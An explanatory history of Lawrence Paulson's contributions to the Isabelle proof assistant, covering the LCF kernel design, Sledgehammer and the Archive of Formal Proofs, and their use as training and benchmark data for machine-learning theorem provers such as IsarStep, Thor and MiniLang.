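# Lawrence Paulson's influence on proof assistants and AI for mathematics

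## Paulson, Isabelle and how a proof is checked

Lawrence Paulson, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, created the proof assistant Isabelle. A proof assistant, or interactive theorem prover, is a program in which a person or an AI system builds a formal proof, and the program checks each step. Engineers use Isabelle to prove that software meets its specification. For instance, Amazon Web Services announced a security component for its cloud servers in December 2025, and Paulson, who worked on the project, reports in *50 years of proof assistants* (2025) that it is supported by 260,000 lines of Isabelle. Mathematicians use Isabelle to check theorems, and AI researchers have trained and tested their systems on its proofs.

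Paulson studied mathematics at Caltech in the 1970s, where he heard the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn lecture on AUTOMATH, de Bruijn's language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check. After a doctorate at Stanford on generating compilers, Paulson joined a project in 1982 on the proof assistant LCF, which Robin Milner and Mike Gordon ran between Edinburgh and Cambridge. Most of what Paulson built later grew out of it. His curriculum vitae lists a Cambridge chair in computational logic from 2002 to 2024 and a fellowship of the Royal Society in 2017. That year he also received the Herbrand Award of the Conference on Automated Deduction (CADE) for his work on automation in proof assistants, the verification of security protocols and formal proofs of deep mathematics.

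### Theorems as a protected type

A formal proof is a chain of very small steps, each applying one of a few fixed rules of inference. Hardly anyone wants to write these steps by hand, so users of a proof assistant generate them with their own or other people's code. That code can contain mistakes, so the designer has to let anyone add proof-finding code without any risk that a mistake in it will make the proof assistant accept a false statement as a theorem.

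Milner's first system, Stanford LCF (1972), had a fixed set of commands and stored every proof in full. Paulson notes in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022) that the computer at Stanford could address little more than 1 MB, and the proofs filled it. In the successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner kept only the theorems. In *From LCF to HOL*, Gordon compares this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out the early parts of a proof to make room for the rest.

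What makes the rubbing out safe is a feature of ML, the programming language that Milner's group designed for the purpose. In ML a programmer can define an abstract type: a type of data together with a list of the only functions that may produce values of it. Milner defined one for theorems, `thm`. Its built-in values are the axioms of the logic, and its functions are the rules of inference. Take modus ponens, the rule that leads from "A implies B" and A to B. In LCF it is a function, MP, that takes two theorems and returns a third:

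```
MP : thm -> thm -> thm

MP (A → B) (A)     returns the theorem B
MP (anything else) fails
```

The ML function MP (modus ponens) checks that its first argument is an implication and that its second is exactly the left-hand side of that implication, as Paulson explains in *Natural Deduction as Higher-Order Resolution* (1985). ML rejects any program that passes MP a formula instead of a theorem, because a formula has the wrong type.

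The kernel is the small part of a proof assistant that alone decides what counts as a theorem. Harrison (2005), in *The LCF approach to proof*, prints a whole kernel for first-order logic on a few slides and uses it to derive "p implies p". The derivation needs two of the kernel's axioms, which hold for any formulas p, q and r:

- addimp: p → (q → p)
- distribimp: (p → (q → r)) → ((p → q) → (p → r))

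Put p → p for q, and p for r, in distribimp. The result is

(p → ((p → p) → p)) → ((p → (p → p)) → (p → p)).

Everything before the main arrow is an instance of addimp, so MP returns the part after it, (p → (p → p)) → (p → p). The left-hand side of this formula is also an instance of addimp, so a second call of MP returns p → p. Harrison's kernel represents a theorem as a formula and keeps no record of the two calls. No record is needed because the formula now has the type `thm`, which it could only get through the rules.

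This design is the LCF approach. In AUTOMATH, by contrast, modus ponens builds a term that contains the proofs of both premises, as Harrison, Urban and Wiedijk show in *History of Interactive Theorem Proving*. The result is a proof object, a stored record of the complete formal proof, which a separate program can check again. An LCF user who keeps no such record has to trust the kernel, and some researchers object to that. Isabelle can produce proof objects on request, according to Wenzel, Paulson and Nipkow in *The Isabelle Framework*, but its soundness does not depend on them.

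Trusting the kernel means trusting every test in it. For example, one rule of logic goes from a statement about x to the same statement about all values, and it is valid only if the proof assumes nothing about x. Paulson shows that without this test, one could assume x = 0 and conclude that every y equals 0. It would follow that if x = 0, then every y equals 0. This implication no longer depends on the assumption, so it would hold for any x, including 0. Since 0 = 0 is true, every y would equal 0, and therefore 1 = 0.

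Code outside the kernel cannot do such damage. Users mostly work backwards from a goal, using functions called tactics to break it into subgoals. Given the goal "A and B", a tactic returns the subgoals A and B, plus a function that later joins the two finished theorems by calling the kernel. If the tactic has a bug, that call fails or produces a different theorem, which wastes the user's time but leaves the logic intact. However, no kernel can detect a definition that does not mean what its author intended. Paulson regards this as the most serious doubt about a checked proof, especially one about a real system such as a security protocol.

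### From Cambridge LCF to HOL

Edinburgh LCF had no "or" and no "there exists". Paulson set out to add them and changed so much else that the result became a separate system, Cambridge LCF, complete around 1985. Gordon credits him with a new simplifier and a package that keeps track of unfinished subgoals, which users had been naming by hand. Gordon also credits him with two programming techniques that became standard, conversions and theorem continuations. A conversion is a function that takes an expression and returns a theorem equating it with another expression. Paulson also worked on the implementation with Gérard Huet in France, exchanging magnetic tapes by post. Their collaboration produced a new ML compiler that made the system about twenty times faster. The main test of the system was a proof, using 36 inductions, that a unification algorithm is correct.

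Few people took up Cambridge LCF, because few liked its logic, which Milner had chosen for reasoning about small functional programs. But Gordon, who wanted to verify computer hardware and decided that higher-order logic was the right language for it, used the code to build the HOL system. He replaced the axioms and rules and kept much of the rest, including the type checker, the management of theories and the tactics. Paulson's contribution to HOL was in this machinery, while the logic and its application to hardware were Gordon's ideas. By 1991, more than 80 projects around the world used HOL. Gordon never made the conditional part of Paulson's simplifier work in HOL, and he later conceded that it would have saved many users a good deal of drudgery.

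### One prover for many logics

Isabelle began as a proof assistant for the constructive type theory of the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf, a much narrower purpose than it has now. Martin-Löf's theory is a dependent type theory, while the Isabelle that people use today rests on simple type theory. Paulson (2017) explains the difference in *Computational Logic*.

Alonzo Church published simple type theory, also called higher-order logic, in 1940. In it, every object has one fixed type. It has a few basic types, such as truth values and numbers, and ways to form types of functions, pairs and sets from them. A set whose elements have type τ has a different type, "τ set", so nobody can write down a set that is a member of itself, and Russell's paradox does not arise. Types cannot depend on values.

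In dependent type theory, a type can depend on a value. For example, there is a type of n × n matrices for each number n, and n may be a variable. In Martin-Löf's theory and the related theories behind the proof assistants Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean, a proposition is a type, and proving it means constructing an element of that type. A proof that every x in A has a suitable y in B is then a function that computes y from x and returns it with evidence that y is suitable.

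Two LCF-style provers for Martin-Löf's theory already existed in 1985. Paulson calls the story of his own prover "a tale of errors" in *Isabelle*, a survey he wrote a few years later. He wanted goals to contain holes that would be filled during the proof. The Polish researcher Stefan Sokołowski had done this in LCF using unification, the process of filling holes so that two expressions become identical. Paulson wrote a large amount of code using this approach, but it did not work because a hole in Martin-Löf's theory can stand for a function, which ordinary unification cannot handle. Huet had published a procedure that can, higher-order unification, in 1975, and had once explained it to Paulson in person. In *How Isabelle emerged from the trends of the 1980s*, Paulson (2022) estimates that he understood 2% of the explanation at the time, which was enough for him to find the paper.

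Higher-order unification can find several answers to one problem. For example, there are four solutions for a function F such that F(3) is the expression 3 + 3: F(x) can be x + x, x + 3, 3 + x or 3 + 3. In general the problem is undecidable, and there can be infinitely many answers. Huet's procedure worked well in practice, which Paulson suspected might be because Isabelle only used it on easy cases.

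With this tool in the kernel, rules of inference no longer had to be functions. An LCF programmer codes each rule twice, once as a function for working forwards and once as a tactic for working backwards, and a logic can have dozens of rules. In Isabelle one just writes the rule down. Modus ponens, and the rule that introduces an implication, become

- (P → Q) ⟹ P ⟹ Q
- (P ⟹ Q) ⟹ (P → Q)

The single arrow is a symbol in whatever logic the user has defined. The double arrow belongs to Isabelle's underlying logic and means that what follows it can be inferred from what precedes it. P and Q are placeholders for formulas.

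A proof consists of rules joined end to end. To prove (A ∧ B) → (B ∧ A), where ∧ means "and", Isabelle first uses unification to match the goal with the conclusion of the rule that introduces an implication. This leaves B ∧ A to prove from the assumption A ∧ B. The rule that introduces "and" splits this into two goals, B and A, and each follows from the assumption by a rule that takes a conjunction apart. The same mechanism handles backward proof, which matches a goal with a rule's conclusion, and forward proof, which matches known theorems with a rule's premises. The type `thm` is still protected, but its values are now theorems of the underlying logic, and the kernel joins them.

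Paulson called Isabelle generic because somebody who wants a new logic can enter its symbols and rules and get the parser, the simplifier and the search tools without having to write them. The underlying logic took longer to settle. The 1986 version handled "for all" with an ad hoc device so slow that trivial subgoals could take minutes. Paulson then designed a replacement modelled on the Edinburgh Logical Framework, a formalism for encoding other logics, but left out its proof objects to save space. The French logician Thierry Coquand told him that he had reinvented intuitionistic higher-order logic. Paulson was pleased, since other people had already worked out its properties, and he adopted it in *The Foundation of a Generic Theorem Prover*. He and others used it to define Martin-Löf's theory, several versions of first-order logic and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory.

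### How Isabelle/HOL took over

In 1990 the only logic in real demand was that of Gordon's HOL, which the generic prover could not express because of how the logic handles types. Types appear explicitly in Martin-Löf's rules, so they could appear in Isabelle's rules too. In higher-order logic they are implicit, and no user wants to prove separately that i + 1 is an integer. Tobias Nipkow, of the Technical University of Munich, solved this with type classes, which are collections of types. Rules could now contain type variables restricted to a given class. The first release of Isabelle/HOL followed in 1991, and Paulson describes it as primarily Nipkow's work.

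Type classes became useful well beyond this purpose once a class could carry axioms. Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel (2019), in *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL*, give the example of the complex numbers. Once someone proves that they form a field and a Euclidean space, a large library of facts about limits, derivatives and topology immediately applies to them, without repeating the proofs done for the real numbers. But one symbol, such as ≤, now had separate definitions for different types, and such definitions can be circular in ways that are hard to spot. In 2006 Steven Obua found that Isabelle accepted some that led to contradictions. Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu later found further circularities, designed checks against them and proved that the checks suffice. An LCF kernel protects the rules of inference, but its protection against bad definitions is only as good as the checks programmed into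 it.

Isabelle/HOL soon eclipsed the other versions. Paulson wrote in 2017 that generic proving had been "less successful" than Isabelle's other founding ideas and that hardly anybody used it. He had begun the project for people who work with constructive type theories, but they preferred to build their own tools. His favourite version, the set-theoretic Isabelle/ZF, yielded a formal version of Gödel's proof that the axiom of choice is consistent with the other axioms if those are themselves consistent, but most other users stayed with HOL. The generic framework was still useful indirectly, because Isabelle/HOL still relies on its way of joining rules and on the search methods that Paulson built around it.

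### Isar, and who made what

Until the late 1990s an Isabelle proof was a piece of ML code, a list of tactics to run. It was useless to a reader without the machine, who could not tell what remained to be proved at any point. Paulson and colleagues liken this to blindfold chess. Makarius Wenzel, then in Munich, replaced such scripts with Isar, a language for structured proofs, in 1999. In Isar the proof about A ∧ B looks like this:

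```
have "A ∧ B ⟶ B ∧ A"
proof
  assume both: "A ∧ B"
  show "B ∧ A"
  proof
    from both show B ..
    from both show A ..
  qed
qed
```

The steps are the same as in the earlier example, but the text states each assumption and intermediate claim. The two dots make Isabelle finish with a standard rule. Longer proofs name an automatic tool instead. Mizar, a Polish system with a proof language close to ordinary mathematical prose, influenced Isar. Mizar's language depended on its particular set theory, but Wenzel based Isar on Isabelle's underlying logic, so it works for every logic defined there. The nested structure also lets the machine check separate parts of a proof at the same time. Wenzel reports in *Interactive Theorem Provers from the perspective of Isabelle/Isar* that re-checking the community's whole archive of proofs once took a night and later took about an hour on eight processor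 cores. He also built the environment in which users now edit Isabelle proofs.

Paulson says he was Isabelle's sole developer "for years" after 1986, and that Nipkow's group played a growing role from 1990. He built on other people's ideas. The kernel was Milner's idea and the unification procedure was Huet's. De Bruijn devised the earliest logical framework, as well as the scheme for representing variables that Paulson adopted, and the treatment of syntax came from Martin-Löf. Paulson combined these ideas and added Isabelle's central one, that a rule of inference can be a statement which the prover joins to other statements. He later wrote much of the proof search, the set theory and the treatment of inductive definitions.

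The Isabelle that people download today is mostly the work of others. The distribution grew from 324 KB in 1986 to 133 MB in 2019, much of it libraries of proofs. Paulson has called Isar the most important of the many contributions from Munich. In 2021, CADE gave Nipkow a Herbrand Award explicitly for leadership in developing Isabelle.

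## Sledgehammer, the Archive of Formal Proofs and the people around Isabelle

An Isar proof is a chain of claims, each with a justification that Isabelle can check. Isabelle's own tools can often supply the justification, chiefly `auto`, which combines rewriting with the proof search that Paulson built. But many claims follow from a few facts that somebody else proved years ago, and no user knows all the thousands of facts in the library. Sledgehammer, which the user starts with one click, searches for those facts and for a short proof that uses them.

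### One call to Sledgehammer

In *Exploiting Instantiations from Paramodulation Proofs in Isabelle/HOL*, Bartl, Blanchette and Nipkow (2025) give the example of a user who wants to prove that x ≤ xⁱ for natural numbers x and i, with i > 0. Sledgehammer passes this goal to automatic theorem provers, which are programs that search for proofs without human help. These provers can handle hundreds of facts but not the whole library, so Sledgehammer first chooses the facts most likely to help, a step called premise selection. Its original filter selects facts that share enough symbols with the goal, then repeats the search with the symbols of those facts. A later filter learns from existing proofs.

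Next, Sledgehammer translates the goal and the chosen facts into a simpler logic, traditionally first-order logic, in which variables can stand for objects but not for functions. Sledgehammer therefore treats functions as objects and adds a symbol, app, that applies one object to another. For example, `map f xs`, which applies the function f to every member of the list xs, becomes app(app(map, f), xs).

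Types are harder to translate. Provers work faster without them, but leaving them out can make false statements provable. For instance, Isabelle has a type with only one element, so any two things of that type are equal. Without the type, this fact becomes the claim that any two things are equal, and a prover can use it to derive other false statements.

Sledgehammer then runs several provers in parallel, such as E, Vampire, cvc5 and Z3. Each of them assumes that the goal is false and searches for a contradiction. In the example, a prover called veriT finds a proof that includes these five facts, where Suc n is the number after n:

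- 1 = Suc 0
- if a ≤ 0, then a = 0
- m ≤ n is false exactly when Suc n ≤ m
- if 1 ≤ a and 0 < n, then a ≤ aⁿ
- if 0 ≤ a, then 0 ≤ aⁿ

These facts cover two cases. If x ≤ 0, then x is 0, and 0 ≤ 0ⁱ. Otherwise x is at least 1, and the fact a ≤ aⁿ applies.

Sledgehammer usually keeps only the list of facts from the external proof and gives it to Metis, a smaller prover inside Isabelle. Metis is much weaker than Vampire, but with five facts instead of hundreds it finds its own proof, and Isabelle repeats each step of that proof in the kernel. The whole process takes 82 milliseconds in this case. Sledgehammer also tries Isabelle's other tools and suggests the fastest one that works, as a single line that the user can paste into the text. Since 2025 it can also work out which values Metis used for the variables in each fact. Filling in those values lets `auto`, which otherwise fails, prove the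 example from two facts in 7 milliseconds.

As with tactics, users don't have to trust the external provers, or even the translation, because a false proof fails at reconstruction. Paulson and Blanchette wrote in *Three years of experience with Sledgehammer* (2010) that Sledgehammer's output "cannot be trusted, but it does not need to be trusted". Sledgehammer extends the LCF approach to large programs that other people wrote.

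### Who built it, and how often it works

Paulson (2022) recalls in *Sledgehammer: some history, some tips* that the idea for Sledgehammer came from Andrei Voronkov, the designer of Vampire, when they talked at a conference, probably in Siena in 2001. Others had already tried to connect interactive and automatic provers, but their systems required a lot of preparation by the user. Paulson wanted the provers to run in the background, select the facts automatically and return a proof that the user could paste in. A grant of £250,000 paid for the work at Cambridge. Paulson and Jia Meng, a doctoral student who finished in 2005, devised the translation and the original filter. Claire Quigley was also on the team.

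Paulson and his colleagues could not get Isabelle to replay the external provers' proofs. As a fallback, they imported Metis, a prover Joe Hurd had written for the HOL system, and used the external provers only to find which facts a proof needed. Kong Woei Susanto did this part of the work, and Sledgehammer was fully operational in 2007. Paulson heard that Christoph Weidenbach, whose prover SPASS they were using, was shocked at how little of its output they kept.

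Paulson calls this first version a prototype and "a mess". Its translation left out so much type information that Sledgehammer regularly suggested proofs that did not work. Researchers in Munich, above all Jasmin Blanchette, then rewrote it. Blanchette and others solved the type problem by finding translations that are both efficient and sound. Blanchette and Sascha Böhme also connected Sledgehammer to SMT solvers, which are automatic provers with built-in arithmetic. Paulson co-wrote their paper, which won a Skolem Award, a CADE prize for influential older papers, in 2021. Other researchers have built similar tools for HOL Light and Rocq, based on Sledgehammer's design.

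*Sledgehammer: Judgement Day* (Böhme and Nipkow, 2010) is an early evaluation of the Cambridge design. Böhme and Nipkow ran Sledgehammer on all 1,240 goals, including 72 that need induction, in seven Isabelle developments whose authors had not used it. The developments included the fundamental theorem of algebra, a security protocol and the fast Fourier transform. With E, SPASS and Vampire running for up to 120 seconds each, at least one prover found a proof for 54% of the goals on average, and Metis could reconstruct a proof for 48%.

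Using several provers helped more than allowing more time. Running all three for five seconds gave a 44% success rate, as high as the best single prover achieved in 120 seconds. Success also depended heavily on the subject. The rate was 63% for the fundamental theorem of algebra but only 18% for the Fourier transform, possibly because sums involve functions that first-order provers handle badly. Metis usually failed because it ran out of time, but about a third of its failures came from missing types.

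The 2010 figures are out of date. Desharnais and Blanchette (2025), in *Sledgehammering Without ATPs*, report that Sledgehammer solved 72.1% of 5,000 goals within 30 seconds, and 74.6% when it could also use Isabelle's own proof search tools. The 2010 study used different goals, so not all of the increase is progress. In both studies the goals came from finished proofs, in which a person had already broken the theorem into manageable steps, so the percentages are shares of those steps and not of whole theorems. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) calls Sledgehammer's performance on systems software "far from satisfactory", although Sledgehammer could often finish a proof once another program had reduced the goal to a simpler one.

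### The Archive of Formal Proofs

Sledgehammer can only find facts that somebody has put in a library. About 15 people maintain the core library that comes with Isabelle. Most other shared Isabelle proofs are in the Archive of Formal Proofs (AFP), which Tobias Nipkow and Gerwin Klein founded in 2004, according to Manuel Eberl's *The Archive of Formal Proofs* (2025). They modelled it on Mizar's library. Paulson is one of the AFP's ten editors and a frequent contributor.

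In 2019 the Archive of Formal Proofs had 480 entries and 2.25 million lines. Its *Statistics* now list 1,042 entries by 613 authors for the development version, with about 330,300 lemmas and 5.5 million lines. The number of entries has become a poor guide to how many people use Isabelle, because one team of three contributed more than thirty of them in 2026.

Authors submit their proofs to the Archive of Formal Proofs with an abstract. A server checks the proofs, and another program looks for bad style. The Archive's *Entry Submission* rules forbid `sorry`, a command that makes Isabelle accept a claim without proof. An editor then reads the submission, which takes between a few days and several weeks. Authors must agree to maintain their entry or find someone who will.

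The AFP's refereeing is lighter than its description as a refereed journal suggests. Eberl, who is also an editor, says that the editors almost always do it themselves and that the work does not have to be novel. He compares the AFP to a data repository such as Zenodo. Isabelle has already checked the proofs, so a referee mainly has to judge whether the definitions and theorems mean what the author says they mean. Eberl admits that the editors do not have the time or expertise to guarantee this, so readers who rely on an entry should check its definitions themselves.

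Unlike such repositories, the AFP comes with a promise that its entries will keep working. Isabelle's developers test each change to the system against the AFP. Without the slowest entries, this takes about 45 minutes on eight machines. Anyone who breaks an entry has to repair it, usually within a week or two. Each release of Isabelle gets a matching release of the AFP. Authors may add to their entries, but they are not supposed to make changes that break other people's work.

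Proofs outside the AFP tend to stop working unless a company or a large research group maintains them. Eberl gives the example of Jeremy Avigad's proof of the prime number theorem, an early landmark. But the promise to keep AFP entries working discourages people from making any changes to Isabelle, because a small change can break many entries.

### One library or a thousand entries

The Lean community instead maintains a single library, Mathlib, which reached 2 million lines in October 2025, as Floris van Doorn (2025) announced in *2 million*. Eberl estimated that year that the AFP was two to three times as large but that Lean was catching up fast. Line counts are hard to compare across languages, and much of the AFP is computer science.

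In Mathlib, contributors build on shared definitions, and reviewers ask them to fit new material to what is already there, so a theorem about polynomials can be combined with everything else Mathlib has on polynomials. But contributors have to wait for reviewers and agree with them about the right level of generality, and anyone who changes a basic definition has to repair whatever depends on it. An AFP author can publish a finished piece of work with its own definitions and style, which suits somebody who has verified one algorithm and does not want to design a general theory first.

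As a result, the AFP fits together less well. Most entries are not used by any other, and even the most popular, a small one about positions in lists, is used by only 26 others. Results about multivariate polynomials are scattered across half a dozen entries on other subjects, which import one another to get at them. Somebody has to move such material to a better place, often into the core library, which only a few people can edit. Eberl says that Paulson is the main person who regularly does this. The work is unglamorous, but it benefits everyone who uses the core library.

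Money is a bigger worry. Paulson and Nipkow have both retired, and Eberl expects Nipkow's group in Munich, which runs the AFP's test servers, to dissolve soon. Eberl suggests a non-profit organisation, perhaps with funding from companies that use Isabelle.

### A hundred theorems

Another way to compare the systems is to count how many theorems from a well-known list of 100 have been proved in each. The Dutch computer scientist Freek Wiedijk keeps this count in *Formalizing 100 Theorems*. HOL Light and Isabelle lead with 95 each, followed by Lean with 83, Rocq with 80, Metamath with 74 and Mizar with 71. Isabelle had 92 in 2025. Every theorem on the list now has a formal proof in at least one system.

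Isabelle's score is good evidence that it can handle a broad range of classical mathematics. But Wiedijk calls the list "rather arbitrary" and most of its theorems elementary, so it is a weak test of whether a system suits modern research. It also doesn't measure the size of a community. John Harrison proved all of the first eleven theorems in HOL Light, while the Isabelle proofs came from about ten people, including Paulson, who formalized Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The list doesn't show whether a proof still works. For the prime number theorem, it credits Isabelle with Avigad's proof, although Eberl and Paulson later added a new one to the AFP.

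### Students and users

Paulson also influenced the field through students who built tools that others now depend on. Florian Kammüller, who finished a doctorate with Paulson in 1999, worked on abstract algebra, where most theorems are about any structure that satisfies certain axioms. Kammüller, Wenzel and Paulson introduced locales for this purpose. A locale is a named package of symbols and assumptions. For example, Paulson and colleagues define one for partial orders:

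```
locale partial_order =
  fixes le (infixl "⊑" 50)
  assumes refl: "x ⊑ x"
    and trans: "x ⊑ y ⟹ y ⊑ z ⟹ x ⊑ z"
    and antisym: "x ⊑ y ⟹ y ⊑ x ⟹ x = y"
```

Users can then prove theorems inside the locale from these assumptions alone. To apply the theorems to the natural numbers, they prove that ≤ satisfies the three assumptions, and Isabelle supplies all the theorems for ≤. This step, called interpretation, is due to Clemens Ballarin, another of Paulson's students from 1999. The same locale also works for ≥, whereas a type class allows only one ordering for each type. Florian Haftmann and Wenzel later unified the two mechanisms, so most locales in use today are type classes. Locales were inspired by sections, a feature of Rocq, but they needed no change to Isabelle's logic. Paulson and colleagues say that Rocq later followed the same principle when it added type classes.

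Jacques Fleuriot, also a student of Paulson's until 1999, formalised part of Newton's *Principia*. Newton argued with infinitely small quantities, so Fleuriot built a version of real analysis in Isabelle that contains them. The thesis won a national dissertation award. Fleuriot now has a research group in Edinburgh, whose members redesigned the AFP's website in 2022. *Lie Groups and Algebras* (Schmoetten and Fleuriot, 2024) uses Kammüller's idea of locales to define Lie groups, which are smooth spaces of symmetries.

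People with no such connection to Paulson have used Isabelle on an even larger scale. The best-known example is seL4, the core program, or kernel, of an operating system. A team in Australia led by Gerwin Klein proved its full functional correctness, meaning that the code never does anything its specification rules out. The team wrote the specification and the proof, and Paulson's contribution was the proof assistant. The seL4 proofs are not in the AFP, so the project has to update them itself whenever Isabelle changes. But Klein helps to run the AFP, and in 2024 he and others added AutoCorres2, a tool for reasoning about C programs, so other Isabelle users can now benefit from some of this expertise.

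Wenda Li started in analysis. In 2014 Li formalised the Sturm–Tarski theorem, which helps to count the real roots of polynomials. Li completed a doctorate with Paulson in 2018. The two have continued to work together, and published an AFP entry on elliptic functions with Eberl and Anthony Bordg in 2025. Li also moved into machine learning and co-wrote *Thor* (2022), which describes a system that combines a language model with Sledgehammer.

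## Isabelle proofs in machine-learning research

Researchers who train language models to write formal proofs need many examples, and Isabelle's users had already written them. By 2020, the AFP and Isabelle's standard library together held 204,000 proved lemmas, on subjects from data structures to the prime number theorem. Because Isar proofs state their intermediate claims, a program can extract each claim together with the facts it depends on. A model can then learn which claims people prove on the way to a theorem, as well as which commands they use.

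### Predicting a missing step

Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *IsarStep*, built a benchmark on this property of Isar. Paulson was one of the four authors, and the same European grant, ALEXANDRIA, supported both him and Wenda Li. The task is to restore a statement that someone has removed from a proof. Take the proof that √2 is irrational, which assumes that √2 = a/b for integers a and b with no common factor. It contains these steps:

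1. 2b² = a²
2. a is even
3. there is an integer c such that a = 2c

The model has to produce the second statement from the first and third, along with any other facts the proof uses to reach the third. In an easier version, it also receives the library lemmas used to derive the missing statement.

Li and colleagues extracted 1.2 million examples and discarded the longest. They kept 820,000 for training, 5,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing, and removed training examples from the same theorem as a held-out example. Their best model reproduced the missing statement exactly in 22.8% of the tests, or 24.3% with the extra lemmas. A different statement can also work, so they used Sledgehammer to check whether the model's answer followed from the earlier facts and led to the later one. This raised the scores to 27.6% and 29.4%. One of the alternative answers revealed a redundant step in Isabelle's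 library. Most wrong answers were well-formed statements that copied parts of the input.

Li and colleagues hoped that such a model would help automatic provers by suggesting steps, but it rarely did. Sledgehammer proved 1,984 of 4,908 test goals directly from the earlier facts, and the model's suggestions let it prove only 61 of the roughly 3,000 others. When given the human author's own intermediate statement, Sledgehammer could complete only 2,243 of the 4,908. Even a model that was always right would have helped only a little, because most of the remaining gaps were too wide for Sledgehammer.

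Other work soon used the same data. For example, *LIME* (2021) used it to compare several pre-trained models with one that had no pre-training.

### PISA and Thor

In 2021 Albert Jiang, Wenda Li and colleagues released PISA, a dataset of Isabelle proofs with an interface that lets a program send proof steps to Isabelle and read the results. The version used in the paper *Thor* has 2.49 million data points, each pairing a proof state, which lists what remains to be proved, with the step a person took next. The training set contains all theorems from Isabelle's core library and 95% of those from the Archive of Formal Proofs. Another 1% of the Archive's theorems are used for validation and 4% for testing. Jiang and colleagues measured success on 3,000 randomly chosen test theorems.

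Thor was built because language models were bad at premise selection. The text of 300 candidate facts and their definitions can exceed 10,000 characters, more than the models of the time could read at once. In the Thor paper, proof steps proposed by the language model advanced the proof only 1.9% of the time when they cited facts from the library, compared with 28.2% when they cited none. Sledgehammer was good at finding facts, so Thor's model was trained to recognise when to call it.

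For each proof state in the training data, Thor's training method checks whether Sledgehammer can prove the current goal. If it can, a special marker replaces the step that the human author wrote. In the proof about √2, the author justifies "a is even" with a line that names two library facts about even and odd numbers. Thor's training data has the marker instead, so the model learns to make the claim without having to name the facts. In practice, many of these steps can be identified without running Sledgehammer, because its suggestions use commands that people seldom write themselves. Isabelle users who had pasted these suggestions into their proofs had already unintentionally labelled much of the data.

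During a test, the model proposes several possible steps, Isabelle runs them, and the search continues from the most promising partial proof. Whenever the model produces the marker, Thor calls Sledgehammer. The search gives up after 300 queries to the model or 500 seconds. On PISA's test theorems, the results were:

| Method | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Sledgehammer alone | 25.7% |
| Language model alone | 39.0% |
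| At least one of the two, working separately | 48.8% |
| Thor | 57.0% |

At least 8.2% of the theorems therefore needed the model and Sledgehammer to work together. For one theorem about the columns of a matrix, the model unfolded a definition and simplified the goal, and Sledgehammer proved the rest. Thor also raised the model's success rate on a set of high-school competition problems from 24.2% to 29.9%.

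Paulson's former student Li co-wrote *Thor*, but Paulson did not. Jiang and colleagues chose Isabelle because Sledgehammer was one of the most mature tools of its kind and the AFP was one of the largest proof libraries. Paulson influenced this work mainly through Sledgehammer, which he had started, and the AFP, whose proofs hundreds of other people had written.

Jiang, Li and others used Isar's structure more directly in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022). A language model turns an informal proof into an Isar outline with the justifications missing, and automatic tools, including Sledgehammer, try to fill them in.

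These results are now dated. Thor's model had 700 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Its success rate also needs careful interpretation because the training and test sets were split by theorem, so a test theorem can come from the same AFP entry as training theorems and may have a similar proof.

### Why researchers moved to Lean

By 2025 most researchers in the field had stopped using Isabelle. In *IsaMini*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted 58 recent papers on proving theorems with language models and found that only 8 used Isabelle. They considered this odd, since Isabelle had a larger library and better automation than Lean. They asked leading members of the Isabelle community and researchers who had switched to Lean what had gone wrong.

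According to the answers, Isabelle had no suitable interface for running many proof attempts at once, which machine learning requires, and Isar, which Wenzel had designed for human readers, was hard for language models to write. In one earlier system, 76% of the failures were syntax errors. Isar has many connecting words whose meanings differ in ways that English does not suggest. `also` and `finally` chain comparisons, so that a ≤ b and b ≤ c give a ≤ c, while `moreover` and `ultimately` only collect facts for the next step. Isar also often allows several ways to write the same argument, so a model sees fewer examples of each.

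Xu and colleagues designed MiniLang, an Isabelle proof language with 16 commands, compared with more than 29 in Isar. In MiniLang every fact has an explicit name, and an improved version of Sledgehammer looks for the justifications. They wrote a program that translated about 85% of the AFP into MiniLang, and fine-tuned two language models on the result. These models improved success on PISA by up to 29% over models that wrote Isar. The best model proved 69.1% of the theorems at the first attempt and 79.2% within eight attempts, while the previous record was 71.0%. So the claims and structure of an Isar proof help a model, but much of the wording that makes the proof pleasant to read hinders it.

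Most of the AI proofs that made headlines in 2026 are in Lean. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote a complete formal proof of the theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye, 2026) reports that the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis had 17.5 million lines when it became public in November.

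The laboratories' reasons for choosing Lean are poorly documented, and the answers that Xu and colleagues collected came from individual researchers. But the choice is understandable. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been leading a community project on Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean since 2024. Most research on AI and formal proof was also about mathematics, particularly competition problems. In another count by Xu and colleagues, 30 of the 46 papers dealt only with mathematics. Isabelle's large collection of proofs about software was no advantage for that work. Paulson himself writes in *Why not just use Lean?* (2026) that people should "of course" use Lean if their colleagues do and its libraries contain what they need.

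### A textbook and a research paper

The newer models can write Isabelle too, without special training on it. In late 2025 the Czech researcher Josef Urban began using ChatGPT and Claude to formalise James Munkres's textbook *Topology*. The first version was 130,000 lines long and written for Megalodon, a proof assistant with only a minimal library. *Formal Proof with LLMs* (Kaliszyk, 2026) describes a version in Isabelle. ChatGPT 5.2 wrote a large formal skeleton, and Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. In 19 active days, the project covered 39 sections of the book (240 pages), excluding the exercises. The result has 693 proved statements and 78,277 lines, about ten lines of Isabelle for every line of the source text.

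Kaliszyk lists Isabelle's existing topology library and Sledgehammer-style proof search among its advantages over Megalodon. However, Isabelle's automation was unpredictable, and a command could run out of control while the model waited for it. The models also had to break arguments into steps of the right size, and it was not obvious where to divide them.

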